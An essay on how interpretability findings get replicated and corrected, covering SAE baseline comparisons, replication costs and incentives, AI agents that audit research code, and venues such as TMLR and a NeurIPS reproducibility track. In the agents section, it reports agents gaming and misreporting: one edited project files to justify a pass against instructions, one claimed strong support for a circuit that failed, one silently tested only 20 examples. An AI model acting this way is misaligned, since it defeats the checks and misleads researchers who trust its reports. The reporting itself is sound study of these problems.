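Defenders of current practice can argue that citations and conference papers are a poor record of follow-up work in interpretability, because the field is small and its members argue on forums, share code and models, and change their minds in public. For example, a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team included replications and negative results that did not meet the team's bar for a paper.

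Researchers have also corrected themselves in forum posts. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) reported results "substantially more negative" than those the pair had posted a few months earlier. In another discussion, which a conference could hardly have produced as quickly, Sam Marks of Anthropic listed results that had lowered his own estimate of interpretability methods. He had helped invent a technique that uses SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicts someone's profession, and one of the results showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected the technique to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

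Shared benchmarks do the same thing more formally. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built one, *MIB*, because researchers had mostly compared new methods with old ones through improvised tests. It covers four tasks, including completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, and five models, one of which they trained to contain a known circuit. Anyone can submit a method to its public leaderboards, which use test examples the submitter has not seen.

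The benchmark also makes an important term more precise. Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is a difference in scores between the right and wrong answers, and "empty" is the model with every component disabled. If the full model scores +3, the empty one −3 and the circuit +1.8, then f is 4.8/6, or 0.8. But some researchers wanted circuits that perform the task well, while others wanted circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes. These goals conflict when a circuit leaves out a head that hurts performance, because f can then exceed 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate f for circuits of ten sizes and report two numbers. One is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards performance, and the other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model.

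On this benchmark, SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons at locating the variables a model uses, and a method that learns from labelled examples did best. Anyone choosing a method can look this up without reading a series of critiques. However, the benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits, and Mueller and colleagues deliberately moved the focus away from the quality of individual circuits. The leaderboards therefore don't show whether a circuit published three years ago is right or whether it exists in a newer model, and researchers still need separate studies to find out.

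### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

SAEs are a good test of how well informal correction works, because so much of the field used them. Two papers made them popular in 2023. Other researchers then designed improved versions, trained large public collections and looked for weaknesses, but they mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activations. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could name three studies, each about a single example, in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, and only two in which they had not.

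Their own comparison imitated how someone would choose a classifier in practice. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the best of five standard methods using a validation set, then repeated the selection with SAE-based classifiers added to the candidates. With plenty of clean data, an SAE-based classifier did best on the validation set for 14 datasets, but adding SAEs slightly lowered average performance on new examples. Adding them also didn't improve average performance when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

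These results show how easily a weak baseline can mislead. At first, the team's classifiers used only the last token of each text, and SAEs beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE classifiers could use every token, the figure rose to 19.6%, which looked like a real advantage. It fell to 8.7% once the team let a baseline use every token too. Kantamneni and Engels write that this happened repeatedly, and that they had wanted SAEs to do well.

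They also found that newer SAE designs reconstructed activations more accurately than older ones but were not significantly better for probing. Researchers had therefore spent more than a year improving reconstruction accuracy without a significant benefit for this task. Potts (2026), in *Methodological Disaster Zone*, estimates that repeating the computing for one public collection of SAEs, DeepMind's Gemma Scope, would cost at least $210,000. Training a logistic regression on the same activations costs very little.

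At least one laboratory reacted quickly once strong comparisons existed. The DeepMind team's two main goals in 2024 were to scale up SAEs and to study how they work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's attempts to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with tricks absent from the training data. A simple linear classifier was nearly perfect. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples, and one that used about twenty features fitted them but did clearly worse than the linear classifier on the new tricks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it.

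By the end of the year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was advising researchers to try simple methods first and introduce complex ones only after baselines had failed. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to work at Anthropic in which simply steering a model's activations had been more effective than complicated techniques.

This speaks well for informal correction, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the negative results came partly from inside the team. Potts believes that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders began to agree with them. In August 2024 he complained publicly that SAEs had no record of empirical successes to justify the field's focus on them. He has a stake in the matter, since he favours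 a rival family of methods and helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. But his account fits the dates, and it resembles what happened to causal scrubbing, whose developers also failed to persuade many people outside their team.

Potts also thinks the field then went too far the other way, treating the limits of one tool as a reason to give up the whole line of work. Marks objected to the DeepMind experiment on related grounds. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that work better in new situations, so the failure was weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. Nanda answered that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and a growing list of technical faults, not this experiment alone. Both still thought SAEs were useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour.

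In December 2025 the DeepMind team released a new collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related tools for models with up to 27 billion parameters, even though fundamental SAE research remained a low priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study complex behaviour. Researchers have also continued to compare SAEs with baselines. A 2026 reply to AxBench argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering after all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, however, SAEs with parts frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when a classifier could use five features.

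The delay in this case came before DeepMind changed course, during the year or more when hundreds of researchers had access to SAEs and logistic regression but very few published a careful comparison of the two. Conference reviewers did not cause it. ICML accepted the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and DeepMind had changed course months before the conference.

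## Who does replications, what they cost and what AI agents change

Conferences can only accept the follow-up studies that people submit, and most people who could replicate an interpretability finding could instead develop their own method, which is usually more likely to help their careers. AI agents that write and run code are reducing the work a replication takes, though so far they are better at finding faults in code than at judging explanations.

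### Time, money and credit

Checking a result takes much less time than publishing what the check found. In *zroe1's Shortform*, Zephaniah Roe estimated that a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid a paper is. Roe thought a small team could check most of the important AI safety papers for about $200,000 a year. At 25 hours per paper, three people working 1,800 hours each could check 216 papers for roughly $930 each. But if the write-up, tests on further models and letters to the authors brought the total to 250 hours per paper, the same budget would cover only about 22 papers, at over $9,000 each.

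Computing costs vary even more. Replicating a circuit in GPT-2 small takes only an ordinary graphics card. For *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, an independent researcher had to rent a machine with eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Roe, in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, expects even a minimal version of a more ambitious replication to cost thousands of dollars in computing. Small grants can cover the cheaper replications. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has made 77 quick grants worth a little over $50,000 in total, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing and access to commercial models, and some of that spending was for replications.

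A rough calculation shows how much depends on credit. Suppose a new method takes six months and has a 25% chance of acceptance, while a replication takes three months and has an 18% chance because reviewers mark it down. If an accepted replication earns a fraction c of the credit for an accepted new method, the expected credit per month is

new method: 0.25 / 6 ≈ 0.042

replication: 0.18 × c / 3 = 0.06c

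The replication is the worse choice only if c is below about 0.69, so on these numbers a review penalty alone does not explain why so few people write replications. Either replications take nearly as long as new methods, which is plausible if reviewers also expect a new tool or benchmark, or supervisors and hiring committees value them much less.

One member of Miller's team, which retested the names circuit and two others, described the work in a forum discussion. He wrote that rerunning a paper's code is usually easy, but understanding someone else's experiment well enough to reimplement it exactly takes a very long time and often brings little reward. He did it mostly because he was building a software library, so he got more out of the work than a paper. He also suspected that many AI safety papers contain important bugs that nobody notices.

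Quicker work may earn no formal credit. Another participant in the discussion spent three hours replicating parts of a much-discussed paper on the day it came out and shared the result on Twitter.

Criticising colleagues is also awkward. Roe found one well-received safety paper to be "mostly false", with good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup, but would not name it. One reader replied that the claim was no better than noise without an example. Another asked whether Roe had emailed the authors, and Roe had not. A student might understandably hesitate to accuse established researchers in public, particularly when the mistake might be in the student's own code, but other researchers can't use a failed replication without knowing which paper it tested.

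Payment can also distort replication work. A reader offered $250 for an honest replication attempt and another $250 only if the original result failed to replicate. Those terms reward carelessness. Roe later gave a similar warning in *Principles*, that a team with a mandate to find papers that don't replicate will find them.

### Students, tool builders and independent researchers

Students can earn a grade for a replication whether or not a conference accepts it, an incentive most researchers lack. In the University of Amsterdam's master's course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency in AI (FACT-AI), students reproduce a published paper in groups and write a report. In the course's second year, its teachers encouraged the groups to enter the reproducibility challenge, and a journal published nine of the reports. Dotsinski and colleagues, who found that adjusting two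 attention heads had much less effect in Llama than in GPT-2, also came from Amsterdam. Course projects favour papers with public code and modest computing needs, so they leave many claims about large models unchecked.

People who build research software replicate papers to show that their tools work. The developers of NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's activations, have been preparing tutorials that reproduce recent interpretability results. Anyone can adapt the code to another model or run it on remote machines. The developers will probably never submit these tutorials to a conference, but the tutorials may save the next person who replicates the results weeks of work.

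Independent researchers test some of the claims that commercial laboratories make about their own models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a null result from the same test on an open model of comparable size. Its author concludes that such introspection is not a general property of large models trained as assistants, and suspects that it depends on how Anthropic trains Claude. One null result can refute a claim about all such models, but only if the test could have detected the effect. The author used a compressed version of the model, and mentions another team that found signs of introspection in smaller open models with a more sensitive measure.

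Sometimes the original team arranges for others to check its work. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude has something like a mental workspace, a set of internal representations it can use for deliberate reasoning. The company released code and invited outside experts to comment. In one of the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, appeared on a public forum. This process is more open than most conference reviewing, although Anthropic chose the reviewers.

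The company's researchers had also said they did not know whether smaller models have such a workspace. *Small models have a global workspace* tested this in five models of 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The clearest example was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as an assistant. None of the five could report what was in its workspace, even when the researcher could read the contents from the activations and change the model's answer by editing them. This extension went well beyond a rerun, and it too appeared as a forum post.

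### Second Look Research

Roe's complaint about unreliable safety papers led to the creation of Second Look Research. One reader said they would probably give at least $100,000 to a group that replicated such papers, and someone who helped run a grant-making fund expected such a group to raise money easily. Roe applied for funding, and in the summer of 2026 the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) hosted a Second Look Fellowship. According to Roe, the fellows were to replicate "load-bearing" papers, which a lot of other work depends on.

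Roe's *Principles* lists five considerations for choosing a paper: how much it influences the way people talk about AI safety, how much research relies on it, how likely it is to fail, how much the replication would cost, and how recent it is. The team implements the paper from scratch, as written, then looks for missing baselines or limitations that are visible only in the code. If the original authors still disagree after discussion, Second Look attaches their comment. By this stage Roe expected most replications to succeed with at most a couple of tiny problems, a much milder view than the first post suggested.

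The fellows' clearest interpretability result came from replicating *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., ICML 2026). A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features partly overlap. Stevinson and colleagues argued that attackers can exploit this overlap to fool the network. The fellows wrote their own code for a small artificial classifier and confirmed all three main claims, including that networks without superposition are much harder to fool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under attack for a network with five dimensions.

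| Features per dimension | Original paper | Released code | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 30.1 |

The released code doesn't quite reproduce the paper's numbers, and its results in the second row make superposition look harmless. The fellows used a stronger attack with several random starting points, which the paper describes but the code omits. With that attack, accuracy fell steadily as the number of features grew. Someone who only reran the code might have doubted a correct claim.

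They also made one of the controls stricter. Successful attacks pointed in almost exactly the direction the theory predicted, with a similarity close to 1, while random changes to the input scored about 0. Random changes that happened to fool the network scored as high as 0.64, so any successful attack will match the theory to some extent, but the real attacks matched it much better.

Much of the group's other work is about how models behave, so it matters for AI safety but is not evidence about circuits or features. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, Second Look reports that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, which is far more capable than the models Google tested. The group has also followed up a study of whether models can use meaningless filler words to hide extra reasoning, and partly replicated Anthropic's work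 on training Claude to avoid harmful actions.

Some readers of *Principles* doubted that replication work was necessary. One asked for a recent safety paper whose early replication would have saved other researchers significant effort. Roe offered a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, but its authors had already published their own account of what was misleading in it. Another reader suspected that AI companies privately replicate any technique they want to use. Roe answered that if they do, nobody outside the companies benefits from the results.

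Second Look now wants to rerun its finished replications whenever a major new model comes out, and would start with one part-time undergraduate. It estimates the cost at up to $5,000 per paper. Adding a model should take one command or, at most, one request to Claude. The fellows found that writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering.

### AI agents that check research

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system called MechEvalAgent to check interpretability research by running it. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Code and receives a project's plan and report along with its code, data and a guide to using them. Separate agents then work through 23 yes-or-no questions in three groups:

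- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether an agent that cannot see the report gets the same results. A further agent compares the two sets of results, in case the first has invented something.
- Generalisability: whether the finding holds for a new model or new data, and whether the method works on a related task.

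Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 projects: ten attempts by an AI agent to replicate published interpretability work, ten in which an agent worked on an open-ended question, and ten written by people. Three of the paper's authors answered the same questions by hand, with one person judging each project.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges on 89% of answers about coherence and 81% of answers in each of the other two groups. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the system could not access or could not run the code. People needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while the system usually took less than half an hour for a project by an AI agent and about an hour for one by people.

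The human judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported another 51 that the judges had missed, so the two agreed on just under half of the 138 failures. The high agreement rates also include the many questions on which both gave a pass. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, while each person looked only once. Some of the extra failures were minor, such as repeated blocks of code that the human judges did not mind.

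Others were serious. One agent was asked to replicate the circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's score difference, which means it scored the wrong name slightly higher on average, yet the agent reported that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published answer from its training data. In another replication, the agent measured a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The human judge noticed nothing wrong, but MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66.

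Over 90% of the projects failed at least one question about reproducibility. AI agents had produced two thirds of the sample, and some failures were due only to missing software packages, so this figure is not an estimate for published interpretability research.

A larger audit by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, covers machine learning in general. It took a random sample of 100 empirical papers from the main track, and its system, AuditOwl, found code for 87 of them. AuditOwl compared each paper's claims with the code, then tried to refute its own findings in a second pass. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between the described method and the code. AuditOwl found the code behind every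 result it traced for only 8% of the papers.

Eleven researchers checked 120 of the 609 findings and judged two wrong and ten trivial. If the rest were similar, about 550 would be correct and worth knowing about. That is a good record, but a real discrepancy need not change a paper's conclusion, and the check did not cover problems that AuditOwl missed. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* cites a different test, in which the best AI model found 46.7% of 92 known discrepancies between papers and code.

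### Explanations and reviewers' time

Running the code can confirm a measurement without confirming its interpretation. An agent that reran any one of the 85 circuits Méloux and colleagues found in a tiny network would have reported success. MechEvalAgent also tests whether findings hold for new models and data, but its tests were sometimes shallow. For instance, it might check only whether another model's early layers had the same general function, which the human judges considered insufficient.

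It is also not enough for an agent to reach the same explanation as the original researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared agents' explanations with human experts' explanations for six published circuit analyses, and found that apparent agreement hid problems with this kind of evaluation. The original explanation may be wrong, or the agent may have read it in training. Agents can also explain a model from its behaviour alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools for examining a model's internals have not clearly improved agents' results. An agent could therefore reach the accepted explanation of a circuit without testing the circuit.

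With agents, two teams can also make the same errors because they used the same AI model to write their code. Using different models would help. Hiding the published result from the agent would also help, but this is difficult with a famous paper.

Coding agents have improved a lot since Bai and colleagues published their results in February 2026, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. During early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access and monitor changes.

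The more immediate difficulty is reviewers' time. If someone used agents to replicate every paper ICLR accepted in 2026 and submitted all 5,355 replications, they would need some 21,000 reviews at about four each, more than a quarter of what ICLR's reviewers wrote that year. Submissions are already growing as writing gets easier. NeurIPS compared 536 papers from its 2025 position paper track with 971 from 2026, and the share that a detector rated as at least half AI-written rose from 28.5% to 70.5%. That track does not publish replications, but nothing about replications would prevent a similar rise.

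Automatic checks can reduce this load if authors run them before submitting. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and calculations, and found an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. If the findings go to reviewers instead, they add to the reviewers' work. A reviewer with four papers and AuditOwl's median of seven findings per paper would have 28 to check, which would take two hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each.

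Many cheap replications do not need four reviewers. Second Look plans to just post the result on its website when it reruns an experiment on a new model and finds no change.

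## Separate tracks and journals for replication work

A replication posted on a website may be sound, but nobody independent has reviewed it and few hiring committees will count it. One journal and one conference track now take this kind of work, and researchers have proposed other venues. These venues could solve much of the problem if people read the papers and employers give credit for them, but they could also make it worse by giving reviewers at the main conferences a reason to send replications elsewhere.

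### TMLR's two questions

TMLR has taken submissions since March 2022 and reviews them year-round. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers consider whether the evidence for a paper's claims is accurate and convincing, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Authors whose evidence falls short may run more experiments or claim less. A reviewer who can't tell whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would. The journal deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and reviewers may not reject a paper because the method it studies is not novel enough.

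This would help the team that gets 74% for the third head instead of the published 75%. To reject its paper for lack of interest, a TMLR reviewer would have to argue that no circuits researcher could learn anything from the result, which is much harder than pointing out that the claim is not new.

TMLR reviewers can still reject a replication that offers no general insight. TMLR gives the example of a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments, even though the exercise may teach the students a lot. The journal could accept a systematic study of a method's robustness that offers practical lessons for readers.

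TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* also exclude papers that only reimplement an idea somebody has already reproduced. This exclusion is harder to justify. In the illustrative calculation where two independent tests gave 88% confidence in a claim, a third success would raise confidence to 95%, removing more than half of the remaining doubt.

TMLR can give a replication a Reproducibility Certification, a public label, if the paper adds something beyond verification. An action editor, whose job resembles an area chair's, nominates the paper, and an editor-in-chief has to approve it. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) lists 8 of these certifications in 2023 and 22 in 2024. The journal published about 550 papers in 2023 and about 908 in 2024, so the certified share rose from 1.5% to 2.4%. The number of certifications is an unreliable count of replications,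 though, because TMLR has also given the label to a paper that, judging by its title, introduces a new model for decision-making (TMLR, 2025) and to a survey of robotics research (TMLR, 2026).

TMLR also considers novelty when it awards a Featured Certification, which is for very high-quality papers with significant, novel contributions that a top conference would probably choose for a talk or a spotlight. The only TMLR papers that ICLR invited to its 2024 conference were those with this certification or the still rarer Outstanding Certification. A year later, ICLR also invited some papers with neither, on the advice of their reviewers and action editors, so a plain replication now has at least a chance of a place there.

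Some people will see TMLR as a lesser venue because it is easier to get into. In 2024 it accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision after review, compared with 39% at ICLR in 2026. TMLR does not have a limited number of places to fill, so the higher rate need not mean that its reviewers check evidence less carefully. Its standing has also depended on indexing. Some universities count only papers indexed by certain databases, and one of these, Scopus, approved TMLR only in January 2025. Before that, a TMLR replication may not have counted at those universities.

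TMLR has an advantage over the conferences when a paper turns out to be wrong, because its editors can retract the paper, even for an honest error, and attach a notice to its OpenReview page. But they can do this only for TMLR's own papers, so if a TMLR replication refutes an ICLR paper, the ICLR paper stays as it was.

### From ICLR 2018 to NeurIPS 2026

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) has tried for eight years to raise the status of this work. Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR 2018 as a small experiment in which participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. According to the organisers' history on the NeurIPS blog, the early reports appeared in ReScience, an open journal for reproducibility in computational science. In 2023 the challenge moved to TMLR, which machine learning researchers know better. Participants also presented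 papers at NeurIPS poster sessions, and in 2025 the challenge held its first standalone conference, at Princeton University.

The organisers say that the field's standard of novelty rewards replication studies poorly, and they describe each of these moves as a way to increase the incentives for such work. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track. This looks like its first permanent place in a major machine learning conference, though NeurIPS calls the arrangement an experiment.

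The challenge has changed what it rewards. When the organisers announced the 2023 edition of MLRC, they reported that reviewers always gave high ratings to papers that tested whether a claim generalised, and accepted them more often. Since 2020 they had given participants a summary template that encouraged them to aim for results beyond the original paper. They have a good reason, since a study that finds where a claim stops holding is more useful than a verdict of "reproducible". But this puts a team with a careful, uneventful confirmation at a disadvantage, even in a programme created for reproductions.

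### The 2026 rules and older findings

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* was open only to papers that TMLR accepted with at most minor revisions between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. Either the authors or a TMLR editor could then nominate a paper. The MLRC committee decided only whether the paper suited the track and whether it should get a talk or a poster. NeurIPS 2026 takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, but authors in this track can present only in Sydney. Their papers are TMLR publications and do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

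The track accepts studies of papers published "in top ML conferences and journals from 2025 to present". NeurIPS gives no reason for the date. It may want researchers to check claims while others are still deciding whether to build on them, which would be sensible. In interpretability, the rule excludes most of the findings that people already rely on. The circuit for indirect object identification and both original accounts of how networks learn group operations are too old. Dotsinski and colleagues' study of true answers and copied falsehoods would not qualify either, because the paper they re-examined came out in 2024.

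The restriction to "conferences and journals" may exclude almost as much work as the date restriction. Companies and independent researchers often publish interpretability work themselves. Anthropic did so with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and causal scrubbing first appeared on a forum. Under a strict reading, nobody could enter a replication of either one, even in a new edition.

Teams can get around the rule by choosing a newer paper that depends on the older finding. For example, Makelov and colleagues used the names task to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a 2025 ICLR paper, so anyone replicating their work would have to look at the names circuit again. The committee may also have been flexible, since the accepted papers include studies of XFeat and B2T, two computer vision methods from 2024.

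Teams had little time to replicate even eligible findings. In 2024, TMLR took a median of 97 days to decide on conference-length papers, so a team needed to submit by about the end of June 2026. That left under seven months to replicate a NeurIPS 2025 paper and write up the results. Three teams published tests of the names circuit in 2024, when the circuit would already have been close to or past the age limit.

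### Sixteen papers

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, of which four are clearly about interpretability. Two separate teams reproduced the same paper on bilinear networks, which are simple enough for researchers to analyse their weights directly instead of running the networks on examples. Another team re-examined SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that connects images with text. The fourth tests a method of training CLIP further to make its decisions easier to interpret. A fifth is borderline because it covers a method that describes an image classifier's biases in keywords.

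Iversen and colleagues won the Best Paper award for their audit of NeurIPS papers with AuditOwl. One of the two reproductions of the bilinear work, by Itay Erlich, May Ben Zion and Jacob Shashoua, won an Outstanding Paper award, as did *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critique of a method for generating text. Interpretability accounts for a quarter of the papers and one of the three prizes, which is a good showing for one research area, although the numbers are tiny.

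Two reproductions of one paper provide the kind of independent second check that interpretability usually lacks. They also suggest that TMLR's editors are not too strict about the rule against repeated reproductions when both papers add something.

The track is very small compared with the rest of the conference. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report 7,896 main-track papers, or about 494 for every reproducibility paper. NeurIPS also has a Journal Track, which presents recent papers from TMLR and two other journals (NeurIPS, 2026).

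| NeurIPS 2026 track | Papers | Who reviews them | Where authors present | Where the papers appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 7,896 | NeurIPS reviewers | Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | NeurIPS proceedings |
| Journal | 88, including 64 from TMLR | The journals | Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | The journals |
| Reproducibility | 16 | TMLR, then a light check | Sydney only | TMLR |

A TMLR paper cannot be in both of the smaller tracks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, one of the 64 papers in the Journal Track, re-examines how researchers find circuits. It did not need the reproducibility label to get into NeurIPS. A team in Europe with a similar paper might well prefer the Journal Track, if only because the team could present in Paris.

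The figure of 16 is not evidence that NeurIPS turned many replications away. At the 2024 rate, TMLR would have awarded about 28 reproducibility certifications during the 15 months of eligibility, and some of those papers would have studied older work. Unless the rate has risen a lot since, the track already includes a fair share of existing replications. If so, the shortage is mostly because few replications get finished, and enlarging the track would not by itself produce more of them.

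Critics can still say that a small track, with papers outside the proceedings and in one city out of three, confirms the low status of replication. But authors may do better there even if it carries less prestige. Suppose a replication has an 18% chance of acceptance in a main track that marks it down, and a 51% chance at TMLR, which was the journal's overall rate in 2024 when withdrawn and immediately rejected papers count as failures. The TMLR route then has the higher expected credit as long as a paper there earns more than

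0.18 / 0.51 ≈ 35%

of the credit for a main-track paper. If the main track accepted 25% of replications, the figure would be 49%. Nobody has measured how hiring committees compare the two, and TMLR may accept replications more or less often than other papers, but the separate route does not need equal prestige to be worth taking.

A more serious risk is that main-track reviewers will start to treat replications as belonging in another track. NeurIPS describes the tracks as complementary and still invites work on the limits of existing methods in its main call, but a reviewer looking for a reason to reject a replication may ignore this. The authors might then be unable to move to the reproducibility track because the paper they replicated is too old. In 2026 they would also have been too late, because NeurIPS announced its main-track decisions on 24 September, six days before the deadline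 for acceptance by TMLR.

### A track for refutations

In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues ask for something more ambitious, a "Refutations and Critiques" track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR with the same prestige as the main track. They chose the name because many misleading papers are reproducible. The studies that predicted the collapse of AI models trained on AI output, for instance, drew correct conclusions from an unrealistic assumption. Other claims, such as "these heads handle names" in interpretability, are too vague to fail a replication. Nicholas Carlini complained that the inventors of InstaHide, a method for protecting training data, called it private without saying what that meant, so nobody could prove them wrong.

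The proposal follows the precedent of NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track. The organisers created it in 2021 after concluding that researchers had too little incentive to publish such work and that the main track's criteria did not always suit it. Schaeffer and colleagues think critiques also need their own rules. They say that anonymous review may be impossible when the evidence includes a public exchange with the original authors, and that reviewers should check that those authors had a chance to answer.

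They propose four tests for a submission:

- The analysis has to be correct, with evidence that reviewers can check for themselves.
- It has to concern a central claim, method or assumption. Reviewers should reject papers that only dispute who deserves credit or complain about details.
- It should help later research, for example by offering a correction or another interpretation, and must not attack people.
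- Reviewers should consider how influential the original work is and how much the critique changes what the field believes.

Schaeffer and colleagues take seriously the worry that such a track would attract hostile or petty critiques, or even organised campaigns against researchers known for famous papers. Besides the tests above, they suggest letting the original authors respond, as journals often do, and holding several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers, since refutations can also be wrong. They would begin with a pilot. Letting the original authors publish a reply would be safer than giving them a vote on acceptance, because the proposal arose partly from the complaint that reviewers connected with a criticised paper are not neutral.

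The fourth test would exclude much of the useful follow-up work in interpretability. A team that finds the names circuit incomplete on sentences with three names has narrowed a claim about one small model, but few people will change their beliefs much as a result. A successful replication could not pass the test at all. In this respect the track would resemble the Negative Results type that NeurIPS already offers in its main track, though it would have better procedures for handling disputes.

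Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to attach accepted critiques to the original papers, as journals do with corrections. This may be the most valuable feature of their proposed track. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers citing findings that failed to replicate seldom acknowledge the failure. Readers who download the original from a conference website would be much less likely to miss the problem if the critique were on the same page. Conferences could add such links for all replications, including successful ones, without creating a new track.

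To show what a submission might look like, Schaeffer and colleagues released a critique of a paper that ICLR had chosen for a talk in 2025. The critique became *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, which won an Outstanding Paper award in the 2026 reproducibility track. Language models generate text by choosing each token at random according to its probability, and the ICLR paper recommended a new way to discard unlikely tokens before each choice. The method discards every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 50%, the cutoff is 5%. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the paper's own evidence, ran further experiments with its code, and concluded that the results did not support the central claim.

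The critique's success partly weakens the case for a new track, because the existing route through TMLR produced a prize-winning refutation of a celebrated paper. But the critique took about a year and a half from its first release to reach the NeurIPS programme, and it appeared there outside the proceedings. It was also written by experienced critics who had already published a proposal on the subject. A student with an equally good refutation of a less famous paper may find the process harder.

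### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues propose leaving conferences as they are and adding a public platform for checking mechanistic interpretability research. Anyone could post a result of any size, with code, and others could comment on it, correct it or continue an experiment its author had abandoned. Each claim could have its own page.

A page for the names circuit, for example, could list the original score of 87% beside Miller and colleagues' criticism of it, the statistical tests by Shi and colleagues, and the causal scrubbing results from a forum comment. A newcomer now has to find each of these separately. Later results could be included even if they were too short or not novel enough for a paper.

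The platform would also have pages where researchers debate good practice. For example, someone might propose that every patching study use several kinds of prompt, and others would post evidence for or against it. Lan and colleagues hope auditors of medical or financial AI could eventually use the guidelines that survive this debate. They also imagine software that records how claims depend on each other. If someone refuted an assumption behind a circuit, the software would lower the circuit's rating and alert everyone following the circuit, but people would have to verify the new rating.

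Lan and colleagues say that the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and that nobody should treat them as a checklist for correctness. This answers a possible concern that fixed standards would discourage unusual research in a young field.

Weak participation is a bigger problem. Lan and colleagues admit that their plan depends on active users and that they have not yet recruited any. They would give contributors public profiles listing their reviews, replications and corrections, much as programmers use GitHub to show their work to employers, but a profile full of replications will help a student only if employers look at it. They also point to the lively technical discussions on LessWrong, where many interpretability researchers already post. Those discussions are decent evidence that people will discuss research without formal credit, but the platform would have to draw them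 away from a site with an established audience. A modest version, with pages that only collect links to existing posts and papers, would need far fewer people and could still make corrections easier to find.

### Workshops and registered reports

Workshops are the easiest place to start, and they have published follow-up work in interpretability, such as de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's. Authors can later submit a workshop paper to TMLR if the workshop had no formal proceedings, although TMLR does not accept expanded versions of conference papers.

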